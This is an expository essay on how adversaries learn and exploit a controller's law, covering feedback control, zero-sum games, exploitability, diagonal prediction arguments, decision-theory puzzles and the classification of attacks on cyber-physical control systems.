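# Adversaries that learn how a controller works and exploit it, and how controllers are designed in response

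## Controllers, disturbances and games: the background

A controller measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it near a desired state. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a house, an autopilot for the heading of an aircraft, and the pancreas, by releasing insulin and glucagon, for blood sugar. Every controller exists somewhere in the world, as a circuit, a program or a piece of tissue, so an adversary can watch it work, learn how it responds, and then create situations where its response does harm. Defenses against this come partly from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and partly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

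### Feedback in one equation

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a furnace, a lung or an aeroplane. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a modern controller as a loop that senses the plant, compares the reading with the desired behaviour, then computes and applies a correction. The plant affects the controller through sensors, and the controller affects the plant through actuators such as motors, valves and heaters. The two therefore form a closed loop, and predicting how either will behave requires considering both.

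A very small plant is enough to show most of what matters:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here k counts time steps. The state x(k) is the plant's distance from where it should be, u(k) is the control, and w(k) is the disturbance, meaning any input that the controller does not choose. In a water tank, for example, x is the level above or below a mark, u is the water a pump adds or removes, and w is rain and leakage. The level does not return to the mark by itself, and every disturbance stays in the total. *Introduction to Online Control* (Hazan and Singh, 2022) uses almost the same equation for a hospital ventilator, where the next lung volume is the present volume plus the airflow over one time step.

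Now let the controller push against the error in proportion to its size, u(k) = −g·x(k). The number g is the gain. Substituting gives the closed loop:

x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k) + w(k)

With no disturbance, each step multiplies the error by 1 − g. A gain of 0.5 halves the error, and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. A gain of 1.5 overshoots, so an error of 8 becomes −4, then 2, then −1. At g = 2 the error alternates between 8 and −8, and above 2 it grows. A gain of 0 leaves the error unchanged, and a negative gain increases it. The error therefore dies out exactly when g is between 0 and 2. More generally, for plants with many state variables, x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) with control u = K·x, Hazan and Singh prove that the error dies out when every eigenvalue of the matrix A + BK has magnitude less than 1. In the small plant, A and B are both 1 and K is −g.

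Applying the closed-loop equation over and over shows where the present state comes from:

x(k) = (1 − g)^k·x(0) + w(k−1) + (1 − g)·w(k−2) + (1 − g)²·w(k−3) + …

The state is a weighted sum of past disturbances, with smaller weights on older ones. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the state cannot in the long run exceed 1/(1 − |1 − g|), which is 2 when g = 0.5. The system is therefore stable in Åström and Murray's sense that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors.

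On these numbers, a gain of 1 looks best because it leaves only the latest disturbance, which no controller of this kind can correct before it arrives. Real designs usually use a lower gain because feedback passes sensor noise into the plant and large corrections take effort. If the designer penalizes effort by adding u² to x² in the cost function, the standard formula that Hazan and Singh derive for such problems gives a gain of about 0.62.

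### The control law and its implementation

The formula u = −g·x is a control law, a rule that maps what the controller has observed to what it does. Machine learning researchers call this a "policy". The implementation is the physical system that carries out the law, including its code, parameters, timing and, if the law calls for random choices, its source of randomness.

A thermostat's law is roughly "heat on below the set temperature, heat off above it", though Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat switches off a little early because the furnace and sensor both lag. One wall unit carries out that law with a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a contact. Another uses a chip, an electronic sensor and a radio link to the owner's phone. Both heat the house in the same way, so in that respect they are the same controller. Someone who knows the law and the sensor's position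 can keep the heating off in either case by putting a warm lamp next to the sensor, but only the electronic unit can also be attacked through a radio link.

Control theory deals mostly with control laws. Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, treats a system as a mapping from input signals to output signals, distinct even from the equations that represent it. Unlike a mapping, an implementation has a location, a clock and a memory chip, and an outsider may be able to access any of them.

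### What to assume about the disturbance

Nothing so far says where w comes from, and designers have worked with three quite different assumptions.

The oldest approach is to treat the disturbance as random noise. In optimal control, as Hazan and Singh summarize it, the disturbances are typically assumed to be independent draws from a bell curve, and the goal is to find the control law with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that in the small plant each w is +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. The random pushes partly cancel, and the long-run average of x² is 1/(g(2 − g)). At g = 0.5 this is 4/3, so a typical error is about 1.15.

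A more cautious designer assigns no probabilities. In *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed only that disturbances belong to given bounded sets, with a limit either on each disturbance separately or on their total energy. If the designer knows only that w stays between −1 and +1, the most they can guarantee for the plant with g = 0.5 is that the state stays within the bound of 2 worked out above. No smaller bound would hold, because a steady push of +1 drives the state to 2. Scherer calls this kind of number, the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input, the peak-to-peak gain.

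The disturbance may also be chosen by an opponent. The limits on w can be the same as before, but the opponent picks w to make the controller do badly, so what the opponent knows about the controller matters. The worst disturbance is a steady push when g = 0.5 and a push that alternates in sign when g = 1.5. In each case the error reaches 2. If the opponent swaps the two disturbances, the error settles at only 2/3. An opponent who learns only whether the gain is above or below 1 can therefore triple the error.

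The word "adversarial" also has a looser use. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such disturbances with statistical noise, and *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary choose the costs too. Both papers give guarantees about regret, the controller's extra cost compared with a benchmark chosen in hindsight. In the second paper, regret over T steps grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. Such a guarantee covers every sequence the model allows, whether or not anyone chose it. In the stricter sense, an environment is adversarial only if an opponent, or a selection process such as evolution, has actually picked its disturbances to make the controller fail.

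None of these assumptions is safe to adopt by default. Goel (2022) notes that a controller may perform poorly when a disturbance falls outside the class it was designed for. Hazan and Singh give the example of a drone flying in wind. Wind is not made up of independent draws from a bell curve, so a design that assumes it is will be too optimistic. But a drone designed for every possible wind will fly slowly and waste fuel on a calm day. Designers who use worst-case methods accept some of that waste in return for the guarantee.

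### Matching pennies

H-infinity control, a method of worst-case design, combines control theory and game theory. According to Hazan and Singh, its development followed from a 1978 paper in which John Doyle observed that optimal controllers working from partial measurements can be fragile when the model of the plant is slightly wrong. The H-infinity problem is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses controls to keep the cost down and the other chooses disturbances to drive it up.

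In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. Matching pennies is one of the simplest examples. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny if the two match, and Odd wins one if they differ.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | Even wins 1 | Odd wins 1 |
| Even shows tails | Odd wins 1 | Even wins 1 |

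A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "heads". A best response is the move that gives a player the best result against a given strategy of the other player. If Odd always shows heads and Even knows it, Even's best response is heads, and Odd loses a penny every round. Odd does no better by always showing tails, or by following an elaborate schedule of heads and tails that Even can work out. Even likewise loses every round in which Odd knows Even's choice beforehand.

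A mixed strategy picks among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability p. Even then expects 2p − 1 from playing heads and 1 − 2p from playing tails, and will choose whichever is positive. Both are zero only at p = 1/2, so if Odd chooses by tossing a fair coin, Odd's average payoff is zero whatever Even does, though Odd can still lose any single round. Odd can tell Even about the coin in advance, but must hide how it lands until Even has chosen.

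Karlin and Peres (2015) state in *Game Theory, Alive* that each player can secure a certain amount on average "even if each player's strategy is known to the other". In pure strategies, Even and Odd can each guarantee only that they lose no more than one penny, which leaves a gap of two pennies between the two guarantees. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that mixed strategies close this gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The two guarantees then meet at a single figure called the minimax value, or just the value, which is zero for matching pennies. A pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone is called a saddle point, and in matching pennies it consists of both players flipping fair coins.

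Being predictable does not always put a controller at a disadvantage, as a one-round game on the small plant shows. The state is x, the controller chooses u, and the opponent chooses w between −1 and +1. Neither sees the other's choice, and the cost to the controller is (x + u + w)². If the controller chooses u = −x, the cost is w², which is at most 1 even if the opponent knows u in advance. The opponent does need to be unpredictable, because a controller that could anticipate w = +1 would choose u = −x − 1 and reduce the cost to zero. The opponent's safe strategy is to choose +1 or −1 with equal probability, which makes the expected cost (x + u)² + 1, never less than 1. The value of the game is therefore 1, and only the opponent needs to randomise.

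Unlike a player in matching pennies, who must choose heads or tails, the controller has a middle option. Setting u = −x is a compromise between the controls that would cancel a push of +1 and a push of −1, and with a squared error this compromise is better than guessing. This is roughly why some controllers can act predictably while others need randomised strategies.

### Exploitability

Most strategies in use are not optimal, and exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain from that. It is how much worse a strategy does against a best response than the best result its player could have guaranteed. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) defines it from the opponent's side, as the best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which is equivalent in a zero-sum game. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Even's best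 response is always heads, which wins 0.2 pennies a round on average, so the exploitability is 0.2. It is 1 for "always heads" and 0 for the fair coin. In the one-round plant game, a controller gain of 0.5 at state 1 leaves an error of 0.5. The opponent pushes in the same direction, raising the cost to 2.25. The controller could have held it to 1, so the exploitability is 1.25.

Choosing between two options with equal probability does not always protect a player from exploitation. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which Hider holds either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. Hider does best to use the left hand with probability 2/3, which limits the average loss to 2/3 of a coin. If Hider uses each hand with probability 1/2, Chooser can always pick the right hand and win one coin on average. The exploitability is then 1/3, the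 same as if Hider always used the left hand.

Definitions differ between papers. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) measures a pair of strategies together, by averaging what each player could gain by deviating. The 60% strategy, paired with a fair coin, scores 0.1 on that measure instead of 0.2.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary decision problem rather than a game, with the fixed strategy as part of the surroundings. This matters for anyone who runs a fixed controller, because an adversary can then use standard trial-and-error learning to look for the best response, which is the solution to that problem. Finding it exactly can be infeasible (two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points), so in large games Timbers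 and colleagues train a program to approximate it.

Timbers and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the number. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on the first move are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. The programs differ in how hard the winning line is to find, and the researchers suggest measuring this difficulty by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

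## The argument, premise by premise

The case for designing controllers with a knowledgeable adversary in mind rests on five premises:

1. A controller that acts on the world must have a physical implementation.
2. An implementation leaves traces, at least in how the controller behaves.
3. An environment with enough time, memory and computing power can learn the control law from those traces.
4. Against a known control law, some disturbance does much more harm than a random one.
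5. Something in the environment selects that disturbance.

If all five premises hold, designers should judge a controller by how it performs against an adversary's best response to it, rather than by its average performance over random disturbances.

The argument does not seem to have a single founding text, though parts of it are old. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *I Can Read Your Mind*, cite two rules from cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle and Claude Shannon's maxim "the enemy knows the system", as reasons not to rely on an attacker's ignorance. They add that outsiders can infer a system's control laws by watching it, then use them to plan stealthier attacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, come closer to the whole argument. They reason that someone could in principle predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically by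 making or simulating an atom-by-atom copy of it. Anyone who can profit from such predictions then has an incentive to set up the situation that makes them profitable.

### A predictor that is wrong every time

The premises hold in their purest form for a machine whose only task is to guess the next bit, 0 or 1, in a sequence. It plays Even in matching pennies, because it wins when its guess matches the bit.

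Let p be any computer program that reads the bits so far and returns a guess. Suppose that p is deterministic and always produces an answer. Let the environment contain another program, q, which includes a copy of p. In each round q runs its copy on the bits so far and outputs the opposite of the guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(no bits), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

Because p is deterministic, the original makes the same guess as the copy, so it is wrong in every round. Against fair coin tosses, it would be wrong only half the time.

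For example, suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It starts with 0, so q outputs 1. Since 1 is now more common, p guesses 1 and q outputs 0. That makes a tie, and the cycle repeats, producing the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. p gets every bit wrong, but a simple program that always guessed the opposite of the last bit would get every bit after the first right.

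To defeat p, q needs little more computing power than p itself uses. It needs p's program, enough memory to run it, and a processor fast enough to finish before the next bit is due. If q keeps its copy in step with the original, each round takes one round of p's work plus the flipping of one bit. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, makes this precise by measuring the complexity of a sequence or predictor as the length of the shortest program for it. The sequence that defeats p is more complex than p by at most a fixed amount, and Legg notes that similar results hold for time and memory wherever flipping a bit takes little of either.

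Legg proves that for any level of complexity, some predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence up to that level, but that such a predictor must be about as complex as the sequences it can handle. A complex predictor can therefore be safe from simple adversaries, but never from one slightly more complex than itself.

Hilary Putnam published a construction of this kind in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam required an ideal method of learning from experience to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) gives a simplified proof, which takes any candidate method and builds a series of objects to defeat it. Whenever the method gives the next object a probability above one half of having some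 property, the object lacks the property, and otherwise the object has it. The method therefore never gives the true outcome a probability above one half. Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. His series is a mathematical object, and the argument does not involve an opponent who plays it against the learner.

Statisticians introduced an opponent into the related problem of forecasting. In 1982 A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated, meaning that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied that no forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. He let nature set the chance of rain according to the forecast. The chance is 70% after a forecast of 20%, and 20% after a forecast of 80%,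 so the forecasts never match the frequencies. Dawid published his own proof the same year. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, explicitly treats nature as an adversary that makes it snow exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below one half. Forecasters can avoid this failure by choosing their forecasts at random, and *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains that any method that guarantees calibration must do so.

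### Inside and outside the environment

A working controller is a physical thing. Few people would deny this premise, but it needs stating because much of the theory of rational action leaves it out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a gamepad. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, so it may also contain copies or models of her.

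AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is in Alexei's position. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI itself. The copying argument therefore fails against it, because q would have to contain a program for AIXI. Engineers can build only computable approximations to AIXI, and an environment with enough computing power can copy those.

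Demski and Garrabrant also illustrate the copying argument with a physical example. Someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, so whatever route it shows, they will build a different one.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines the difference between the two positions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the environment's response depends on what the agent has done. In an "extended" environment, the response may also depend on what the agent would do in some other situation, which the environment determines by simulating it.

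In one of their examples, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. Pressing it earns a point and not pressing it loses one. In a room without a button, the agent loses a point if the simulation shows that it would have pressed one, and gains a point if not. Always pressing averages −0.5 points a turn and never pressing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. These algorithms link each press to the point it earns but not to the penalty, which falls in other rooms, where the agent's actions don't affect the reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related result by Bell and colleagues, who showed that agents that learn a value for each action may never settle on the best policy if the rewards depend directly on the policy.

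### What a controller gives away

How much a physical controller reveals is a matter of degree. If it sits in a locked building and an adversary can see neither it nor the plant, the argument does not apply. But hiding only the controller is seldom enough, because its job is to change the plant, which the adversary may still see. In the small plant from the background section, with the control u(k) = −g·x(k), an adversary who adds no disturbance and sees the state go from 4 to 2 can work out that u was −2 and the gain is 0.5. The same adversary learns nothing about the gain while the state is 0, because every gain then gives a control of zero. An adversary who has a poor sensor, or who does not know what other disturbances were acting, can only estimate the gain.

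He and his colleagues give the example of a drone watching a team of robots on reconnaissance. An attacker could use the robots' tracks to estimate where they had been, which might reveal their base, and to identify the robot with the most influence on the others. With enough data, the attacker could also learn the robots' control laws.

An adversary who can observe a system's signals may still be unable to learn how it works. Yuan and Mo (2015), in *Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered an adversary who can read both the control signals and the sensor data but starts without a model of the plant. They proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for the adversary to identify the plant. They also designed a controller that makes the plant unidentifiable but performs somewhat worse. Their controller hides the plant rather than the control law, but a control law can be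 just as hard to identify when several different laws would have produced the same data.

Alexander and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two agents act identically in every history that can occur and differ only in what they would do after an action that neither ever takes. An observer could never tell them apart by watching, but someone with a copy of the program could. A less contrived controller might behave oddly only at a temperature that the plant has not yet reached, and an observer could not know this.

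However, adversaries rarely need to know the whole control law. In the small plant, an adversary only needs to know whether the gain is above or below 1. People are also predictable enough to exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its human opponents' next moves from their past ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds, winning 61% more often than it lost.

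An attacker also benefits from observing a fixed controller for longer. *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2018) models an intruder who at first only listens, then takes over the loop, sending false readings to the controller and harmful commands to the plant. The model assumes that the controller has perfect knowledge of the plant and the intruder starts with none, on the grounds that the controller has had much longer to tune itself. The controller's advantage shrinks as the intruder listens.

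### When knowledge does harm

An adversary may know a control law perfectly and still be unable to exploit it. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that no adversary could exploit a policy that played a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the same as a saddle point. The control u = −x in the one-round plant game is an example.

When the small plant runs for many steps, how much knowledge helps the opponent depends on the gain g. With coin-toss pushes, the typical error is 1/√(g(2 − g)). For gains up to 1, the worst pushes drive the error to 1/g, which is √((2 − g)/g) times the typical error.

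| Gain | Typical error, random pushes | Error, worst pushes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.62 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a gain of 1, an opponent with perfect knowledge can cause no more error than random pushes would. At 0.1, the controller corrects so slowly that the effect of a steady push builds up over dozens of steps, and the opponent can make the error more than four times as large as random pushes would.

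Like a player in matching pennies, the bit predictor has no middle option, so the premise that an adversary's knowledge does harm applies fully to it.

### Who selects the disturbance

For most plants, the weakest premise is that something chooses disturbances for the harm they do. Most disturbances occur regardless of their effect on the controller, as when rain falls on a water tank whether or not the tank will flood.

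Statisticians and philosophers have argued over a mathematical version of this doubt. Mark Schervish showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails to be calibrated. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, since any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answered with a different notion of size, from topology, under which the sequences that defeat a forecaster are typical. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a string of bits by as much as they like. One player wants the forecaster to fail, and whatever the other has written, she can add bits that go against the forecasts until the forecaster's record is bad again.

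Neither Dawid's result nor Belot's establishes how often real surroundings are hostile. Dawid's probability of zero comes from the forecasters' own assumptions, and Belot's "typical" does not refer to any process that produces weather. But Belot's proof suggests that an adversary who controls the disturbance only part of the time can still ruin a controller's record, if each turn can last long enough.

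Whether anyone gains from a controller's failure is a better guide to whether it will face an adversary. Burglars benefit from a predictable alarm, but hardly anyone gains when a thermostat leaves a house cold. Selection can also produce adversaries without intent. If parasites vary at random and those that evade an immune response leave more offspring, later generations will consist largely of parasites that the response handles badly.

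### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a thought experiment in which the adversary's motive is plain. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all of this. He has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

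Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. He pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents on average, so his expected loss to the seller is 25 cents. If he declines, he loses nothing.

Yet causal decision theory, a leading theory of rational choice, recommends buying. The theory judges an action only by what it can cause, and a purchase today cannot change what the seller did yesterday. The buyer knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller cannot have expected him to take both. His probabilities that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least 50 cents, but after buying it he can infer that it is probably empty.

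The seller does not have to be this good at predicting. Since the buyer always takes a box, she could be right half the time by tossing a coin, and any accuracy above that is enough. With 51% accuracy, she could put $2.02 in the box she expects him to leave. He would still expect a profit, and she would earn about a cent per sale on average.

In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday the buyer thinks about his Tuesday purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He has lost money for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

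Oesterheld and Conitzer call the simple offer a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory and discuss several objections. One is that such prediction is impossible. They answer that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Another is that the buyer could toss a coin that the seller cannot predict. Under the original rules he would then gain 50 cents per purchase on average, but the seller can change the rules and leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss the coin. A defender might also say the theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer think few decision theorists will accept this, and that predictable agents such as computer programs need good advice too.

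Other replies change the theory. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each box by the worst of them, will decline to buy. So will a follower of evidential decision theory, who treats his own choice as evidence about what is in the boxes. The Monday version is harder to assess because it involves choices at different times, and Oesterheld and Conitzer urge caution about judging a theory by such cases. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses this version alongside another 2021 paper, by Gallow, that raises a similar problem for causal decision theory.

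Control engineers can learn from this dispute without settling it. The buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and unrelated to how he decides, but the seller chose them by predicting how he would decide. A designer who assumes that disturbances are independent of the control law makes the same mistake if an opponent has read that law.

### When the controller studies the adversary

A controller can also learn about its adversary and act in a way the adversary does not expect. The adversary can anticipate this, the controller can anticipate that in turn, and the reasoning has no natural end. Demski and Garrabrant point out that two agents will loop forever if each tries to predict the other by running its computation.

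Suppose p tries to predict q by simulating it. This means simulating q's copy of p, which is itself simulating q, and so on. To produce a guess in practice, p must stop at some point and fall back on a default. If q has time to run p through to this default, q outputs the opposite and wins as before. If q runs out of time first, q has to guess instead. The advantage goes to whichever side has more computing power or can wait longer before acting, and that side may well be the controller.

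Adversaries also need secrecy. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor announces. The predictor can then be accurate only if it keeps its prediction from that person.

In game theory, the regress can also end at a saddle point, where neither player gains by thinking one step further. In rock-paper-scissors, the saddle point is to play each move with probability 1/3. A controller that can reach such a point does not need a model of its adversary. Demski and Garrabrant object that standard game theory assumes the players know what the game is like and leaves out how they would learn it. They describe a solution based on "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle, but it requires agents with unlimited processing power.

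### How much weight the best response deserves

Even when all five premises hold to some degree, they do not imply that a designer should consider only the best response. Defences built against an attacker with perfect knowledge can be overly conservative and reduce performance, according to He and colleagues.

The small plant illustrates the trade-off, with the cost of each step again x² + u². A gain of 1 has a cost of 2 per step under both random and worst-case pushes. A gain of 0.62 has a cost of about 1.62 under random pushes and 3.62 under the worst ones. If an adversary is active for a fraction f of the time, the lower gain has an average cost of about 1.62 + 2f, so it is the better of the two unless the adversary is active more than about 19% of the time. That threshold falls steeply if a single large error does lasting damage, as when an overflowing tank ruins nearby machinery.

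## What the adversary is assumed to know, see and do

In the calculation that ended the last section, the adversary knew the controller's gain and could push as hard as the limits on the disturbance allowed. A weaker adversary would do less damage, and the more cautious design would then be the better choice less often. How safe a controller is therefore depends on what the adversary can do, and researchers usually assume that it can do a great deal. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that much of the literature assumes the adversary fully knows the plant, the controller and the detector, which raises an alarm when sensor readings stray too far from what a model of the plant predicts. They consider this a useful worst case, but acknowledge that real adversaries may know only part of the system, or nothing about it.

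### Knowledge, listening and interference

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) sorts adversaries by three resources. Model knowledge is what the adversary knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector. Disclosure resources are the sensor and control signals the adversary can read during the attack. Disruption resources are the signals the adversary can alter or block, along with any direct access to the plant. An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources. Someone who jams a radio link has disruption resources and needs no knowledge of the system.

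Most attacks combine the resources:

- In a replay attack, the adversary records normal sensor readings and plays them back while interfering with the plant, which takes listening and altering but no model of the system.
- In a covert attack, an adversary who knows the whole system and can alter every signal removes the traces of its own interference from the readings.
- In a zero-dynamics attack, the adversary uses perfect knowledge of the plant to compute a false control signal that moves the plant without changing the sensor readings.

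An adversary can carry out a zero-dynamics attack without eavesdropping or knowing anything about the controller, because the attack exploits the plant. The sensor readings stay as they would have been without the attack, so the controller doesn't react to it, and keeping the control law secret is no defence. The attack does serious damage only to plants in which a growing input can stay hidden from the sensors.

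An adversary can also eavesdrop to gain knowledge for designing stealthy attacks later, as Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*.

### Five levels of knowledge

"Knowing the controller" can mean knowing any of five things:

- **The design method** is the procedure that produced the control law.
- **The control law** is the rule itself, including any probabilities with which it picks its actions.
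- **The current state** is the situation to which the controller is applying the law.
- **The present action** is the control, seen early enough for the adversary to respond within the same step.
- **The coin toss** is the output of the controller's source of randomness, known before the controller acts on it.

An opponent can sometimes work out the control law from the design method. For example, an opponent who knows that the designer of the small plant minimised the average of x² + u² can compute the gain of 0.62 without watching the plant. If the designer tuned the gain on private data, the opponent would also need that data.

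The following example shows how much each level of knowledge helps an opponent. Every hour, a controller sends water through one of two pipes. The better pipe carries 4 units and the other carries 2. Each hour, the north pipe has an 80% chance of being the better one, and the controller measures which pipe is better. The opponent can block one pipe at a time and can move the block once, halfway through the hour. The table gives the highest average amount of water per hour that the controller can guarantee. The opponent in each row also knows everything listed in the rows above.

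| What the opponent knows | Controller with a coin | Controller without a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Design method | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Control law | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Current state (which pipe is better) | 1.33 | 0 |
| Present action (which pipe is open) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Coin toss, in advance | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent knows the law but not which pipe is better. The controller with a coin opens the south pipe when south is better and tosses a fair coin when north is better. If the opponent blocks north, the average flow is 0.8 × ½ × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the opponent blocks south, it is 0.8 × ½ × 4, which is also 1.6, so the opponent gains nothing from knowing the law. A controller without a coin does best by always opening the better pipe. The opponent then blocks north, and water gets through only in the 20% of hours when south is better, for an average of 0.8.

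The controller without a coin can do as well as the one with a coin until the opponent learns which rule it follows, provided the manufacturer chooses at random, for each unit, between "always open the better pipe" and "always open south". The random choice at the factory replaces the coin.

Once the opponent also knows which pipe is better, a controller that doesn't toss a coin delivers nothing. With a coin, the controller should open the better pipe only a third of the time, which guarantees an average flow of 1.33. An opponent who can see which pipe is open corrects a wrong guess after half an hour, which halves the average flow to 0.67. An opponent who knows the toss in advance blocks the open pipe from the start, so nothing gets through.

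Designers often have to judge from the application whether the adversary sees the controller's current action. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, study an adversary that changes the probabilities of the noise at each step. The controller gains nothing by randomising if the adversary sees its action first, but the best policy may have to be random if the adversary does not. They suggest assuming that the adversary sees the action when managing investments, where the surroundings may react to what the controller does. In a factory that makes goods to order, the time until the next order does not depend on how fast the factory is working on the current one, and a designer who assumes that it does will be too cautious. In the pipe example, the coin still helps against an opponent who sees the open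 pipe, but only because the opponent needs half an hour to respond.

### What the adversary can react to

In control theory, the information pattern specifies who knows what, and when. Over many steps, it must also specify whether the adversary can respond to the controller's past actions. An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves in advance, while an adaptive one chooses each move after seeing those actions.

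Suppose that in matching pennies Odd tosses a coin once, before the first round, and then shows that side for 100 rounds. Even knows this method but not how the coin landed. An oblivious Even wins 50 rounds on average, whatever list of moves it has prepared. An adaptive Even sees Odd's first penny, copies it from then on, and wins 99.5 rounds on average.

The difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries disappears if the controller is deterministic and nothing else in the plant is random. An oblivious adversary who knows the control law can then simulate the entire run beforehand and plan the best move for every step. A guarantee against oblivious adversaries is enough for disturbances such as rain, which don't react to the controller, but a controller that randomises against a person who can watch it needs a guarantee against adaptive adversaries.

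In distributionally robust control, the designer has a model of the plant's random behaviour but lets an adversary replace the model's probabilities with others from a given set. The adversary knows the controller's policy. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) classifies such adversaries more finely, by whether their choices may depend on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the state alone. If the plant has only one state, an adversary of the last kind has nothing to base its choices on, so it amounts to noise with an unknown but fixed distribution.

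The designer chooses among these based on what the real plant might be like. An adversary that uses only the state represents a plant whose probabilities are unknown but never change. An adversary that uses the history can represent a plant with hidden variables, because the effects of those variables look to the controller like a dependence on the past.

A controller can sometimes learn how a restricted adversary behaves and exploit it. Suppose the opponent in the pipe example knows the control law but not which pipe is better, and has to block the same pipe every hour. A controller with memory soon learns which pipe is blocked and uses the other, so in the long run it delivers at least 2.4 units an hour instead of 1.6. If the opponent can choose independently at random each hour, and blocks north two-thirds of the time, memory doesn't help and no controller can average more than 1.6.

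Wang and colleagues examined 36 combinations of assumptions about the controller and the adversary. For each, they asked whether a designer can always find the best guarantee by dynamic programming, a standard method that works backwards from the future and uses only the current state. The method can fail in five combinations, all of which allow the controller to use more information than the adversary. These failures are closely related to the controller's ability to learn how the adversary behaves.

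### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation quoted by Park and Park, 2026, in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Kerckhoffs's principle is that security should not rest on keeping a design secret. Users should have to hide only a key, which they can change if it leaks. In the pipe example, the controller with a coin meets this standard, because publishing its law does not weaken it as long as the tosses stay secret. Many control laws, including u = −g·x, have no equivalent of a key. Their designers can satisfy the principle only by making knowledge of the law useless or by adding randomness.

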